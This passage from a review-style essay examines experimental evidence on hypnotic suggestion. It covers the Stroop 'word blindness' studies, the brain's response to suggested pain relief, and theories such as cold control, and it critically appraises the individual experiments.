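In their 2022 study, they tested four strategies directly, without mentioning hypnosis to the participants: looking away from the word, blurring it, focusing on a single letter, and keeping the goal of naming the color in mind. The first of the two experiments included 57 students, 10 of them highly hypnotizable. Each student did five blocks of 144 trials, one block for each strategy and one with no strategy.

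Looking away and blurring substantially reduced interference in both experiments, so ordinary people have at least two simple ways to produce a result that looks like word blindness. But neither strategy made people faster on the clashing words. Those responses became much slower, according to a summary that Parris and two colleagues published before the study appeared. Palfi and colleagues therefore concluded that the suggestion probably doesn't work through either strategy.

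One weakness in this argument is that the suggestion also encourages people to be quick and tells them the task will be easy. A highly motivated person might look slightly away from the word and also speed up on every trial, and the two effects together would resemble the effect of the suggestion. The first experiment also included only 10 highs, too few to show much about whether highs are unusually good at these strategies.

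Eye tracking makes the combination less likely. In *Look into my eyes*, Parris, Hasshim and Dienes (2021) had 16 people, ten highly hypnotizable and six moderately so, answer by looking at a patch of the same color as the letters instead of using their fingers. Each word appeared only when the person was looking at the center of the screen. The suggestion still reduced interference after the researchers removed trials with smaller eye movements, which could have been attempts to look at the end of the word.

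Parris and colleagues also measured pupil size, because pupils widen when people make more mental effort. If hypnotic responses happen without effort, the suggestion should have made the pupils smaller, but it made them larger. They concluded that the experiment had motivated people to control their attention more than they usually would.

The wider pupils are the most direct evidence about effort in these studies, but excitement widens pupils too. The condition without the suggestion also lacked a hypnotic induction, so either one could have widened the pupils. Motivation alone wouldn't easily explain why cash rewards do so little. People may be more willing to make an effort for a hypnotist than for a small payment, or the suggestion may help them understand how to use that effort.

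Parris and colleagues also considered whether the interference had moved to a later point instead of disappearing. In an experiment in 2000, people named colors aloud under a strict deadline. The deadline cut the interference before they began to speak from about 110 milliseconds to 70, but the clashing words then made them take about 45 milliseconds longer to say the answer. People who hurry after the suggestion might do something similar. Parris and colleagues looked for a delay in the eye movements themselves and found no evidence of one.

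### Signs that people still read the words

If people really saw the words as foreign characters, matching words couldn't help them and clashing words couldn't slow them down. The 2012 experiment by Parris, Dienes and Hodgson provides a test of this. They screened 180 students and tested 19 highs with and without the posthypnotic suggestion. The next word appeared either half a second or three and a half seconds after each answer. The longer interval was similar to that in the earlier studies by Raz's group. At the end of each block, the students rated how meaningful the words had been, from 1 (no meaning whatsoever) to 5 (the exact meaning of an English word).

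| | Short interval, no suggestion | Short interval, suggestion | Long interval, no suggestion | Long interval, suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference (ms) | 54 | 6 | 52 | 56 |
| Facilitation (ms) | 15 | 19 | 20 | 13 |
| Meaningfulness (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

At the short interval, interference almost disappeared, but facilitation did not. Matching words still made people faster, so they must have processed at least some of the words' meaning. The evidence is only moderately strong because facilitation was small to begin with, and Palfi and colleagues note that the suggestion's effect on it varies between studies.

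The ratings also suggest that people still understood the words, at least roughly. The average rating after the suggestion fell between 3, which meant that the person knew the rough meaning of the words, and 4, which meant that she knew the meaning even though the words did not seem to be English.

At the long interval, the suggestion did not reduce interference. Parris and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found the data about 3.7 times as probable if the suggestion had no effect as if it had some effect. At the short interval, the data were only about 2.3 times as probable if interference had disappeared as if it had just fallen, so they claim only that the suggestion reduced interference, not that it eliminated it.

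Parris and colleagues propose that people apply the suggestion afresh to each word, and that its influence fades if the next word takes too long to arrive. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the difference between the intervals, because the effect at the short interval was stronger in people who had already done the long block. But the proposal doesn't easily fit Raz's results, since his group found the effect at about the interval where Parris's group did not. To account for this, Parris and colleagues suggest that some people can keep the suggestion active for longer. Because their study had only 19 participants, the discrepancy may also mean that the effect varies more between samples than the early studies implied.

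### Which stage changes

For the word RED in blue letters to make a person press the red key by mistake, she has to recognize the word, understand it, and let its meaning influence her response. The suggestion could weaken any of these steps, but only a failure to recognize or understand the word would be word blindness.

In 2012 Augustinova and Ferrand tried to separate the effect of a word's meaning from the effect of a competing answer. They used words that suggest a color without naming one of the possible answers. SKY in red letters brings blue to mind, but it competes with the correct answer much less directly than BLUE does. Semantic conflict is the slowing caused by meaning alone, and response conflict is the extra slowing caused by a competing answer. After the suggestion, response conflict fell substantially, but semantic conflict did not fall significantly. Augustinova and Ferrand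 concluded that people were still processing the meaning of the words.

Parris and his colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a non-significant change isn't evidence of no change, and that nobody had replicated the result. Their eye-tracking experiment included color words that were not possible answers, such as ORANGE when there was no orange patch. The response times were inconclusive about which kind of conflict had fallen. But pupil measurements showed that conflict from meaning was still present after the suggestion, which supports Augustinova and Ferrand. *Application of the ex-Gaussian function to the effect of the word blindness suggestion* also supports them, because its analysis of how reaction times are distributed found evidence against word blindness.

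There is also evidence that suggestion weakens reading. *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* cites a finding that suggestion reduced the N400, a negative ERP peak about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which researchers associate with processing the word's meaning. It also cites reduced activity in the fusiform gyrus and the temporal lobe, and interprets both findings as less automatic activation of word meaning. But a smaller response doesn't mean that people stopped processing meaning, and people who concentrate hard on the ink may well process the word less deeply.

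How a suggestion works may depend on its content. In *Now You See One Letter, Now You See Meaningless Symbols*, Perri, Bianco and colleagues (2021) compared a suggestion to focus only on the central letter with a suggestion to see meaningless symbols. They found that both reduced errors, but through different brain mechanisms, so we shouldn't expect all such suggestions to act at the same stage of processing.

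In *Hypnosis and Cognitive Control*, Zahedi (2026) says it is still unclear whether suggestions reduce automatic reading or improve people's control over competing responses. He leans toward control, partly because suggestions can also improve people's ability to update information in working memory. That ability depends heavily on pursuing a goal, so a suggestion that improves it probably does more than switch off an automatic habit. The gibberish suggestion may not work the same way, but this finding makes the control explanation more plausible.

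The evidence best fits the view that people still recognize the words after the suggestion, perhaps less fully, and that the words have less influence on which key they press. The suggestion changes more than what people report, because they got faster on trials where they normally can't help being slow. But the change in processing is weaker than the one the suggestion describes, since most of it seems to happen while people are choosing an answer. "Word blindness" is therefore a misleading name for the effect. A useful test would be to show the same people words in a script they can't read, and to see whether the suggestion makes their responses to ordinary words more like their responses to that script.

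The name may fit people's reports of their experience a little better, but those reports did not always match their performance. In the 2012 experiment, the suggestion lowered meaningfulness ratings by about one point at both intervals but reduced interference only at the short one.

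## Does a suggestion of less pain change the brain's response to a painful stimulus?

Researchers can check reports of suggested color against what is on the screen, but a pain rating has no correct answer. If a hypnotized woman says that a hot probe on her hand barely hurts, nobody can show that she is wrong. Ratings certainly fall after suggestions. In controlled experiments, direct suggestions of pain relief under hypnosis lowered pain by about 42 percent in highly suggestible people and 29 percent in moderately suggestible people, and did little for the rest. It is harder to find out where the change happens between the skin and the rating.

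### The route from skin to cortex

Pain usually begins with nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to heat, cold, pressure or tissue damage. Fast fibers carry the first, pricking pain, and slower ones carry the dull ache that follows. These fibers run to the spinal cord, where other cells pass the signal to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* (Miltner, Franz and Naumann, 2024) reports that signals travel from there to the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex (S1 and S2), the ACC and the insula, a fold of cortex hidden under the side of the brain. The brain also sends signals down to the spinal cord that can weaken or strengthen the incoming ones, so a suggestion could in principle act on the pain signal before it reaches the brain.

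People can also distinguish how intense a pain is from how unpleasant it is. For example, a heart attack and heartburn may feel similar but provoke very different emotions (Hofbauer, 2002, *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Pain Perception and Its Alteration by Conscious State*).

Based on evidence from patients, researchers suspected that the somatosensory areas handle mainly the intensity of pain and the ACC and insula mainly its unpleasantness. After surgeons cut part of the cingulate cortex, patients had weaker emotional responses to pain. One patient with a stroke in S1 and S2 felt no pain when researchers applied a hot laser to the affected arm, but reported a vague unpleasant feeling that was hard to locate. This idea is difficult to test in healthy people because a hotter stimulus normally feels both more intense and more unpleasant. Pierre Rainville, Catherine Bushnell and their colleagues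 in Montreal used hypnotic suggestions to try to change one without the other.

### Suggestions about unpleasantness and about intensity

The Montreal group ran two PET experiments in which people held one hand in warm (35°C) or painfully hot (about 47°C) water for a minute at a time. The researchers measured the brain's response to pain by subtracting the warm scans from the hot ones.

In the first experiment, reported in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Rainville, Duncan and colleagues suggested that the hot water would feel more or less unpleasant. Participants' ratings of unpleasantness changed while their ratings of intensity stayed about the same. ACC activity was higher after the suggestion of more unpleasantness than after the suggestion of less, but S1 activity did not differ significantly. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic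 Modulation of Pain Sensation* (1998), a symposium paper from the same group, reports that ACC activity also rose and fell with the unpleasantness ratings after the researchers controlled for differences between people and in rated intensity.

In the second experiment, Hofbauer, Rainville and colleagues (2001), in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, gave suggestions about intensity instead. They scanned ten people, chosen from 22 because they could reliably change their pain ratings. For each person, they set the hot water to a temperature that the person had rated between 40 and 80 out of 100 for pain. Each person had four scans in an ordinary state and four after an induction with no suggestion about pain. They then had two scans with the suggestion of more pain and two with the suggestion of less, in an order that varied.

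The induction alone changed neither the ratings nor the response to pain in the regions of interest. The suggestions changed the intensity ratings as intended (F = 22.89, p < .001), but they also changed the unpleasantness ratings (F = 11.58, p < .001). The table shows how the two suggestions in each experiment differed in their effects on the brain. For the second experiment, t values above 2.5 are significant.

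| Region | "More unpleasant" compared with "less unpleasant" | "More intense" compared with "less intense" |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Slightly lower, not significant | Higher (t = 2.91) |
| S2 | No response to pain in either condition | Higher, not significant (t = 2.28) |
| ACC | Higher | Higher, not significant (t = 1.43) |
| Insula | No difference | Higher in the middle (t = 3.00), lower at the front (t = −2.62) |

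Hofbauer and colleagues called this a double dissociation because the suggestion about unpleasantness changed activity in the ACC but not S1, and the suggestion about intensity did the reverse.

### Could compliance explain the pattern?

This result is hard to explain as participants trying to please the hypnotist, because someone who feels the same pain but reports a different number has no obvious reason to have a different response in S1. General excitement wouldn't explain it well either, since someone who becomes tense after hearing that the pain will get worse should respond more strongly in both regions, whichever kind of suggestion she has heard. The comparison between the two suggestions is also well controlled, because the water, induction and task were the same and only the suggestion varied.

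But the dissociation depends on two results that were not statistically significant, in small samples of different people. Miltner and colleagues report eight participants for the first experiment in their text but five in a table. In the second experiment, ACC activity changed in the same direction as S1 activity, but changed less. If the two measurements had equal and independent errors, the difference between t values of 2.91 and 1.43 is only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Hofbauer reports no test of whether the suggestion affected S1 more than the ACC, or of whether the two experiments differed.

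In the second experiment, participants' ratings of the pain's unpleasantness changed, but their ACC activity did not change significantly. If the ACC represents unpleasantness, its activity should have changed too. Hofbauer and colleagues propose that the ACC matters most when unpleasantness depends on what the pain means to the person, and less when it follows from intensity. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

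Participants may also have concentrated on the hand when the suggestion was about burning and stinging, and on their feelings when it was about how bothersome the pain was. Bushnell, Duncan and colleagues (1999) had already found, in *Pain perception*, that S1 responds less to a painful stimulus when people attend to something else. Their paper also describes the role of S1 in pain as controversial, and another group concluded in the same year that S1 does not represent pain intensity at all. If that group was right, the S1 result might reflect attention to the hand rather than the strength of the pain.

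Selecting participants who could reliably change their ratings favors people who respond to suggestion, but it also lets in people who only change what they say. One of the ten scored just 1 on a twelve-point hypnotizability scale. However, including people who only changed their answers should have made the effect on S1 smaller, which makes the positive result somewhat more impressive.

S1 activity differed significantly between the suggestion of more pain and the suggestion of less, but neither differed significantly from hypnosis without a suggestion about pain. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the suggestion of less pain had lowered S1 activity, the suggestion of more pain had raised it, or both. Only S2 was significantly less active after the suggestion of less pain than after hypnosis without one (t = −2.6).

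### Less pain from a pleasant memory

Faymonville, Laureys and colleagues (2000), in *Neural Mechanisms of Antinociceptive Effects of Hypnosis*, tested a method that their hospital in Liège had used in more than 1,800 operations, together with local anesthetic and light sedation. Patients relive a pleasant memory under hypnosis, with no mention of pain. For the PET study, the researchers chose 11 highly hypnotizable people from 30 volunteers and applied a hot probe to the base of the right thumb. They compared hypnosis with rest and with vividly imagining a pleasant memory without hypnosis.

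Participants rated the heat as less intense and less unpleasant under hypnosis than at rest or while imagining the memory, and imagining the memory did not reduce pain significantly compared with rest. These results make ordinary distraction a less likely explanation, although participants may have expected more pain relief from hypnosis than from imagining.

The brain results are weaker. No region's response to heat differed under hypnosis at the researchers' corrected threshold. In the ACC, blood flow rose more steeply with pain ratings under hypnosis than in the other conditions, but this difference was only just significant (p = .047). Blood flow that rises with pain is the opposite of what we would expect if the ACC were suppressing pain, and we can't tell from a correlation in 11 people which caused which. Faymonville and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the ACC brings about the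 pain relief.

The study by Faymonville and colleagues also fits poorly with the Montreal results, because intensity and unpleasantness fell together and ACC activity was related to both. They cite an earlier study by Kiernan and colleagues in which the two ratings remained closely correlated under hypnosis (r = 0.88). In their own experiment, the painful heat produced no detectable response in S1 in any condition, so the experiment could not have shown a reduction there.

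In 2009 Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, some of them from the same group, used fMRI and a laser that delivers brief pulses of heat without touching the skin. According to Miltner and colleagues, they tested 13 highs awake and under hypnosis, again with pleasant memories, using pulses of the same strength in both conditions. Painful pulses activated S1, the insula, the brainstem, the thalamus and the ACC when participants were awake, and these regions responded less under hypnosis. This is better evidence than the PET study that the response to an unchanged stimulus can become smaller, and it involves the thalamus, which lies early on the route. But the experiment had no imagery or distraction condition, so the smaller responses could come from thinking about something pleasant instead of attending to the laser.

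Two fMRI studies come closer to testing a suggestion of less pain. Casiglia and colleagues (2020) had 20 highly hypnotizable people put a hand in icy water with and without hypnotic suggestions of pain relief. S1 was less active with the suggestions, and they concluded that hypnotic pain relief blocks signals before they reach the primary sensory areas. That goes beyond the evidence, since attention can also lower activity in S1, and the two conditions differed in the induction as well as the suggestion.

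*Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation* (Desmarteaux, Streff and colleagues, 2021) avoids the second problem. The researchers hypnotized 24 people and, before each series of painful electric shocks to the leg, suggested more pain, less pain or a normal sensation. The main result, according to the introductory editorial *Mechanisms and Effectiveness of Complementary and Alternative Medicine for Pain Management*, was that activity in three brain regions while people listened to the suggestion of less pain predicted smaller responses to the shocks in the ACC, the thalamus and the back of the insula. This links the suggestion to the later response, although a correlation across people can't show that the activity during listening caused the reduction.

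Miltner and colleagues find the imaging studies much more consistent than the ERP studies, and at a coarse level they are, because suggestion usually changes activity somewhere among the regions that respond to pain. The imaging studies agree less about the direction of the change. In the review's table, seven studies have an increase in the ACC, two a decrease, and one both. This count is hard to interpret because the table lists an increase for Hofbauer's experiment, in which heat activated the ACC but the suggestions did not significantly change its response. The table apparently mixes the brain's response to pain under hypnosis with the effect of the suggestion itself. The ACC also responds to conflict, as in the Stroop studies, so neither an increase nor a decrease would directly measure pain relief.

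### Suggested pain without a painful stimulus

In 2004, Derbyshire and colleagues suggested pain that had no physical cause, instead of suggesting pain relief. They compared it with real and imagined pain, and the color studies mostly lacked such comparisons. Matthew Whalley, who worked on the study, describes it in his summary *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*. The researchers chose highly hypnotizable people who could hallucinate pain and attached a heat probe to the hand. In one condition, the probe became painfully hot. In another, participants expected the same heat, but the probe stayed off and the pain came from suggestion. In the third, they imagined the pain.

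Participants reported varying degrees of pain in response to suggestion. Real and suggested pain both increased activity in the thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate cortex and prefrontal cortex, while imagined pain produced very little activity. *Hypnoanalgesia and the study of pain experience* also reports that suggestion activated pain regions more than imagining did.

This result is strong evidence against the view that people only change their answers, and it counts against ordinary imagery as an explanation more clearly than the PET study of suggested color did. But participants in the suggestion condition also believed that the probe was about to burn them, and expecting pain activates many of the same regions. When they knew that they were only imagining, they presumably did not expect pain. In a fairer comparison, participants would have been told to expect heat that never came, without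 a suggestion to feel it. The study also included only people selected for their ability to hallucinate pain, so it doesn't show how common that ability is.

### Does suggestion act on the spinal cord?

Researchers can look for changes below the brain by measuring the R-III reflex, in which muscles pull the leg away from a painful shock to a nerve in the lower leg. Circuits in the spinal cord produce this reflex automatically. In 1995 Kiernan and colleagues found that hypnotic suggestions of pain relief reduced the reflex as well as people's ratings of the pain's intensity and unpleasantness. This suggested that the brain had weakened the pain signal in the spinal cord.

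The 1998 experiment by Danziger and colleagues, which Miltner and colleagues describe, complicates that explanation. They selected 18 highly hypnotizable people who reported marked pain relief and suggested to them that their left leg was insensitive. Across the whole group, it took a stronger electric current to cause pain. The reflex became much weaker in 11 people but stronger in the other seven. The late brain response to the shocks fell by similar amounts in both subgroups.

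The people whose reflexes became stronger also reported relief, so weakening the signal in the spinal cord isn't necessary for hypnotic pain relief. Danziger and colleagues suggested that different people use different strategies. The 11 whose reflexes weakened may have reduced the signal in the spinal cord, but the reflex alone can't show this because it also depends on the nerve cells that drive the muscles. Relaxing the leg may weaken the reflex without changing the pain signal sent to the brain, and tensing it may strengthen the reflex.

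Other bodily responses provide little support for an early change. In Hofbauer's experiment, putting the hand into hot water raised the heart rate by 3.8 beats per minute after the suggestion of more pain and by 3.6 after the suggestion of less. Danziger and colleagues also found no change in these automatic responses. Some earlier studies found weaker bodily responses to pain during hypnotic pain relief, but relaxation could explain that. One later experiment found lower heart rates and skin conductance during hypnosis in both highly hypnotizable and less hypnotizable people, although the highly hypnotizable people had more pain relief.

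The body's own opioids could suppress the pain signals. In 1975 Goldstein and Hilgard tested this with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, which didn't significantly reduce hypnotic pain relief. If the brain does weaken pain signals in the spinal cord after a suggestion, it probably doesn't rely mainly on opioids.

### The first half second in the brain

Like the experiment with the suggested board, ERP studies of pain measure the N1, P2 and P3b. Miltner and colleagues write that the P2, which occurs about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, is larger when the stimulus feels stronger. Researchers often combine the N1 and P2 into the "vertex complex", measured at the top of the head. The P2, vertex complex and P3b are so closely related to pain that one researcher called them "quasi-objective measures" of it.

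Some of these measures do fall after suggestions of pain relief. In 1990, Arendt-Nielsen and colleagues gave painful laser pulses to eight highs and found that the vertex response was smaller when they suggested less pain and larger when they suggested more. Zachariae and Bjerring compared 10 highs with 10 lows. Suggestions reduced pain in both groups, but the brain response fell significantly only in the highs. In *Pain Modulation in Waking and Hypnosis in Women* (2015), De Pascalis, Varriale and Cacace used electric shocks and found that suggestions of pain relief under hypnosis reduced the N140 and P200 in highs but not significantly in lows.

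Kropotov and colleagues (1997) found a similar result using electrodes inside the ACC of a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who responded well to hypnosis. After suggestions of pain relief, the patient gave lower ratings of pain and distress, and the ACC responded less to painful stimuli. Recording inside the brain avoids the uncertainty about where a scalp signal comes from, but the result comes from a single patient with a psychiatric disorder.

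The ERP studies as a whole are much less consistent. Suggested pain relief reduced reported pain in all nine later experiments reviewed by Miltner and colleagues. But the vertex complex shrank in only four of the seven studies that measured it, and the P300, which includes the P3b, shrank in only two of five. The N1 increased in two studies, decreased in one and did not change in the others. Such counts can understate an effect when studies are small, and these studies also used different suggestions.

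Two experiments are harder to dismiss as too small or insensitive, because distraction did change the brain response. Friederich and colleagues (2001) applied painful laser heat to the hands of highly hypnotizable people, once while they were hypnotized and imagined wearing a glove soaked in painkiller, and once while they listened to a short mystery novel. Both conditions reduced reported pain. The story also reduced two peaks in the brain response, the N200 and the P320, but hypnosis with the imagined glove did not significantly reduce either.

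Houzé and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 20 people who received painful shocks to a nerve in the leg. Reported pain fell with suggestions of less pain and rose with suggestions of more, but two EEG rhythms did not differ between these conditions. One of these rhythms, which reflected the evoked response in the first half second, was weaker during distraction than during hypnotic pain relief.

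These results are the best evidence in the pain literature that hypnosis changes only what people report. If hypnosis lowered the ratings about as much as the story did but didn't change the measures that normally follow felt pain, participants may simply have given lower numbers. The electrodes may also have missed a change in the ACC and the insula, which lie several centimeters below the surface. Miltner and colleagues point out that scalp electrodes pick up little of their activity. Another possibility is that a suggestion changes how a person evaluates pain without changing the peaks that distraction affects. Friederich and colleagues preferred this kind of explanation and concluded that hypnosis and distraction control pain by different mechanisms.

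If hypnosis blocked the pain signal on its way to the cortex, the early peaks in the brain's response should shrink reliably. *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia*, a 2026 review, reports that reductions in pain go with smaller late peaks in several studies, but with smaller early peaks only in some, especially in highly hypnotizable people or with strong suggestions. This pattern is less favorable to the idea of a blocked signal. The late changes could mean that a person treats the pain as less important, or that they have decided not to call it strong. Few of these experiments tested the second possibility by asking some people to pretend.

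### Expecting less pain without hypnosis

In *The subjective experience of pain*, Koyama and colleagues (2005) used fMRI to study people who expected pain but were not hypnotized. The more pain people expected, the more active their thalamus, insula, prefrontal cortex and ACC became before the painful stimulus. When the researchers led people to expect a milder stimulus than they received, they reported less pain, and S1, the insula and the ACC responded less.

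These are most of the regions that change after hypnotic suggestion. A hypnotist who says that the water will hurt less gives people a reason to expect less pain, so expectation may explain much of the effect. That makes it less likely that a special state is needed, but the effect would still be more than a change in what people report, since expectation also reduced the brain's response to the stimulus.

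Experiments that give the same suggestions with and without an induction support this. In a conference abstract, Derbyshire, Whalley and colleagues report that suggestions changed pain more after an induction in both patients and healthy people, but that the difference was small in absolute terms. An induction with no suggestion about pain generally gives little relief.

Placebo treatments work partly through expectation, so they would be a useful comparison for hypnotic suggestion, but we can learn little from the few hypnosis experiments that included one. In the experiment by Zachariae and Bjerring, hypnotic suggestions reduced pain, while a sham anesthetic spray didn't reduce it at all. Suggestion may do more than expectation, or people may not have believed in the spray. An informative comparison would need a placebo that lowers pain ratings about as much as the suggestion does.

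### A brain measure trained on pain

Most of these studies ask whether a region became more or less active, and each region has other functions besides pain. A newer approach uses a pattern across many places in the brain. The best known is the neurologic pain signature (NPS), which researchers built by training a statistical model to predict people's pain from fMRI scans. Applying it to a new scan gives a single number:

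NPS response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is the activity at one place in the brain, and each w is a weight that the model learned from earlier scans. Because researchers fix the weights in advance, they can't choose the regions that happen to support their hypothesis, and they run one statistical test instead of thousands.

According to *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, the NPS predicts pain from heat, pressure and electric shocks. It does not respond to harmless warmth, cues that warn of pain, social rejection, unpleasant pictures or the sight of someone else in pain, so it is far more selective than activity in the ACC. But it mostly tracks pain due to stimulus strength and explains little of why the same heat hurts more on one occasion than on another. Researchers developed a separate pattern, the stimulus intensity independent pain signature (SIIPS-1),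 to capture that variation. In principle, the two measures together can distinguish a change in the response to the painful stimulus from a change in how the brain evaluates it.

*Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training* applied both patterns to pain after mindfulness training. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied either pattern to hypnotic pain relief.

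If a suggestion of less pain lowered the NPS response while the stimulus stayed the same, it would be much harder to argue that people were only changing their ratings or imagining something pleasant. If only the SIIPS-1 response fell, the suggestion would probably be changing how the brain evaluates a pain signal that still arrives at full strength. If neither response changed, it would be more plausible that only people's reports had changed, but this wouldn't prove it, because neither pattern captures everything that contributes to pain. The scans that Desmarteaux and colleagues collected would be a good place to start, because their study used the same induction and the same kind of shock throughout and compared suggestions of more, less and normal pain.

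## Do hypnotized people produce these changes themselves without knowing it?

A suggestion could change how the brain handles a stimulus because the person changes it on purpose. A woman told that a gray picture is full of color may imagine the colors as vividly as she can without realizing it. She is then roughly right when she says she sees color, but wrong when she says it appeared by itself.

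Dienes and Perner argue in *Executive control without conscious awareness* (2007) that people generally produce hypnotic responses themselves without knowing it. They call this cold control theory.

### Intending something without knowing it

The theory builds on the philosopher David Rosenthal's view that a mental state is conscious only if the person also has a thought about being in that state, called a higher-order thought. Patients with blindsight, which follows damage to the brain's visual areas, can tell accurately whether an object is moving up or down while insisting that they see nothing. On Rosenthal's account, they do see the movement, but not consciously, because they have no thought that they are seeing it.

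Dienes and Perner apply the same idea to intentions. Suppose a hypnotist suggests to a woman that a mosquito is buzzing near her. According to cold control theory:

1. She forms the intention "imagine a buzzing mosquito". This is a first-order state, because it is about the mosquito and not about her own mind.
2. She carries out the intention with the same mental control that she would use to imagine a sound at any other time.
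3. Normally she would also have the higher-order thought "I am intending to imagine a mosquito". This time she doesn't, or she has the inaccurate thought that she intends nothing of the kind.
4. Because she doesn't recognize the buzzing as her own work, it seems to happen by itself, and she takes it for a sound that she is hearing.

The name is a pun on the initials of "higher-order thought", since this is control without the HOT.

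The best reason to think that people form an intention is that many suggestions require them to override a habit. A stage hypnotist may suggest that someone has forgotten the number 4. The person then counts the fingers of one hand as "1, 2, 3, 5, 6" and can't explain the extra finger. Habit alone would produce the 4, so something must be holding it back every time it comes up. Psychologists call this executive control, and they usually assume that people are aware of using it.

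The theory may also explain why some suggestions are harder than others. About 80 percent of people pass simple movement suggestions, such as a hand sinking, about half hear or feel a suggested mosquito, and only about 10 percent hallucinate a voice. Dienes and Perner propose that the more effort an intention takes, the harder it is to remain unaware of it. They suggested testing this by asking people outside hypnosis to rate how much effort each task takes.

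If the theory is right, highly hypnotizable people are unusually good at not noticing what they intend, rather than unusually imaginative or able to concentrate. Palfi and colleagues cite some support for this. Hypnotizability is moderately related to a tendency to have inaccurate thoughts about one's own intentions, but tests of sustained attention and of suppressing unwanted responses do not predict it.

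### Accounts on which control itself changes

Other theorists think that hypnosis changes more than awareness. In Ernest Hilgard's neodissociation theory, the part of the mind that plans and monitors actions splits in two, with a barrier of amnesia between the halves. One half produces the response, and the half that reports the person's experience is unaware of having done so. Hilgard's main evidence was the "hidden observer". Hypnotized people who had denied feeling pain sometimes reported it when the hypnotist asked to speak to a hidden part of them.

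Dienes and Perner point out that in many studies only about half of highly hypnotizable people, or roughly 5 percent of the population, produce a hidden observer, whereas most people respond to at least some suggestions. Spanos also argued that the hidden observer's answers depend on what the situation seems to call for.

In the dissociated control theory of Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers, hypnosis weakens the frontal lobes' control over behavior. Suggestions can then trigger actions directly, much as a red light triggers braking in an experienced driver. The action feels involuntary because the person didn't intend it. The missing number 4 is hard to explain this way, because weakened executive control should make people worse at overriding habits, not better.

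Kirsch's response expectancy theory is simpler. People who expect a response tend to have it, without needing to intend anything.

| Account | What produces the response | Is "it happened by itself" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Cold control | An intention the person is unaware of | No |
| Neodissociation | An intention in a split-off part of the mind | Only for the part that reports it |
| Dissociated control | The suggestion, which triggers the action directly | Yes |
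| Response expectancy | The expectation of the response | Yes |

Dienes and Perner object that expectation doesn't normally make people see things. Someone may fully expect to find her keys on the table, but she won't see them there if the table is empty. In a 2002 experiment by Wagstaff and colleagues, people looked at blank sheets until they were completely confident that the next one would be blank too. The next sheet had an 8 on it, and all of them saw it. This is a good argument against the idea that any expectation can change perception, but a weaker one against Kirsch's theory, which concerns how people expect themselves to react more than what they expect to see in front of them.

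It is hard to find a result that only one of these theories can explain. People who try not to think of a white bear usually can't stop thinking of it. Bowers and Woody asked people after hypnosis not to think of their favorite car for two minutes, and highs succeeded better than lows. They concluded that highs did not intend to suppress the thought, since intending to would have brought the car to mind. Dienes and Perner reply that highs could have intended to suppress it without being aware of the intention, which would also have kept the car out of their conscious thoughts.

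Dienes and Perner did name one experiment that could separate the two theories, in which magnetic pulses applied to the scalp would briefly disrupt the frontal lobes. They predicted that people would then respond less to suggestion, because they would be worse at carrying out their intentions. Dissociated control theory predicted that people would respond more. In 2013 Dienes and Hutton disrupted part of the left frontal lobe and found that people responded more. Alcohol had a similar effect in another experiment.

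Supporters of cold control now count these results in its favor, arguing that this part of the frontal lobe helps people keep track of their own mental states. That may be true, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, which matched the rival theory's prediction. Palfi and colleagues acknowledge that the pulses and the alcohol could have impaired executive control as well as self-monitoring, in which case dissociation theories could also explain the results. They also note that a later experiment failed to confirm that disrupting the area impairs people's awareness of what they see.

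### Can people do the same thing on purpose?

Cold control theory holds that a hypnotic response differs from a voluntary one only in the person's awareness of the intention. If so, people should be able to do deliberately, by the same means, whatever they can do after a suggestion. Results with the word blindness suggestion seemed to contradict this, because highly hypnotizable people could reduce Stroop interference after the suggestion but apparently not without it.

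Palfi and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing the suggestion with a deliberate request. Among the 48 highly hypnotizable participants in their preregistered experiment, interference was 100 milliseconds with neither, 72 after the suggestion and about 68 after the request. These data would be nearly four times as probable if the two worked equally well as if the suggestion worked better.

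In the pilot study, the suggestion cut interference by 34 milliseconds, while the request cut it by only 9. Before the main experiment, the researchers rewrote the request to make it clearer that participants could do voluntarily what they had done under hypnosis. This could explain why the request worked better the second time. The change is fair if the theory is about what people can do when they know how, but the new wording also revealed to participants what result the researchers expected.

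Participants could have produced that result by holding back after the suggestion. To check, the researchers compared people who did the suggestion condition first, and so didn't yet know about the request, with people who did it second. They found no sign of holding back, but the evidence was too weak to rule it out.

Another possibility is that participants responded hypnotically both times and reported more control when following the request only because the instructions implied that they should have it. On average they rated themselves as somewhat hypnotized even when following the request (1.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.5 after the suggestion). A difference in whether they described the effect as perception or imagination would be harder to explain this way, because the instructions didn't mention that distinction, but the evidence for such a difference was weak.

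Palfi and colleagues also found that people who reduced interference more after the suggestion reduced it more after the request (r = .70), which they took as a sign that people used the same strategy both times. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured both reductions from the same baseline. Anyone who happened to show high interference in the baseline block would seem to improve in both of the others. Even if everyone's scores were only random error, equally large in all three blocks, the two reductions would correlate at about .5.

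The theory would be more convincing if someone could say what the strategy is. Looking away from the words and blurring them don't reproduce the suggestion's speedup. The remaining candidate is imagination. Palfi and colleagues suggest that people might treat the words as if they were foreign without seeing them any differently, and that this might help them resist the wrong answer. They cite MacLeod's finding that a suggestion to lose the ability to read did not reduce interference, so the idea of gibberish seems to matter. In their own data, people who experienced more meaninglessness after the request reduced interference more, but the same relationship after the suggestion was mostly too weak to be sure of.

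The equal effects are evidence against dissociation theories, but they don't show that participants intended their response to the suggestion. Response expectancy theory also predicts equal effects, since people's expectations were equal. Palfi and colleagues mention elsewhere that measured expectations don't fully account for hypnotic responses, although the measures may be unreliable.

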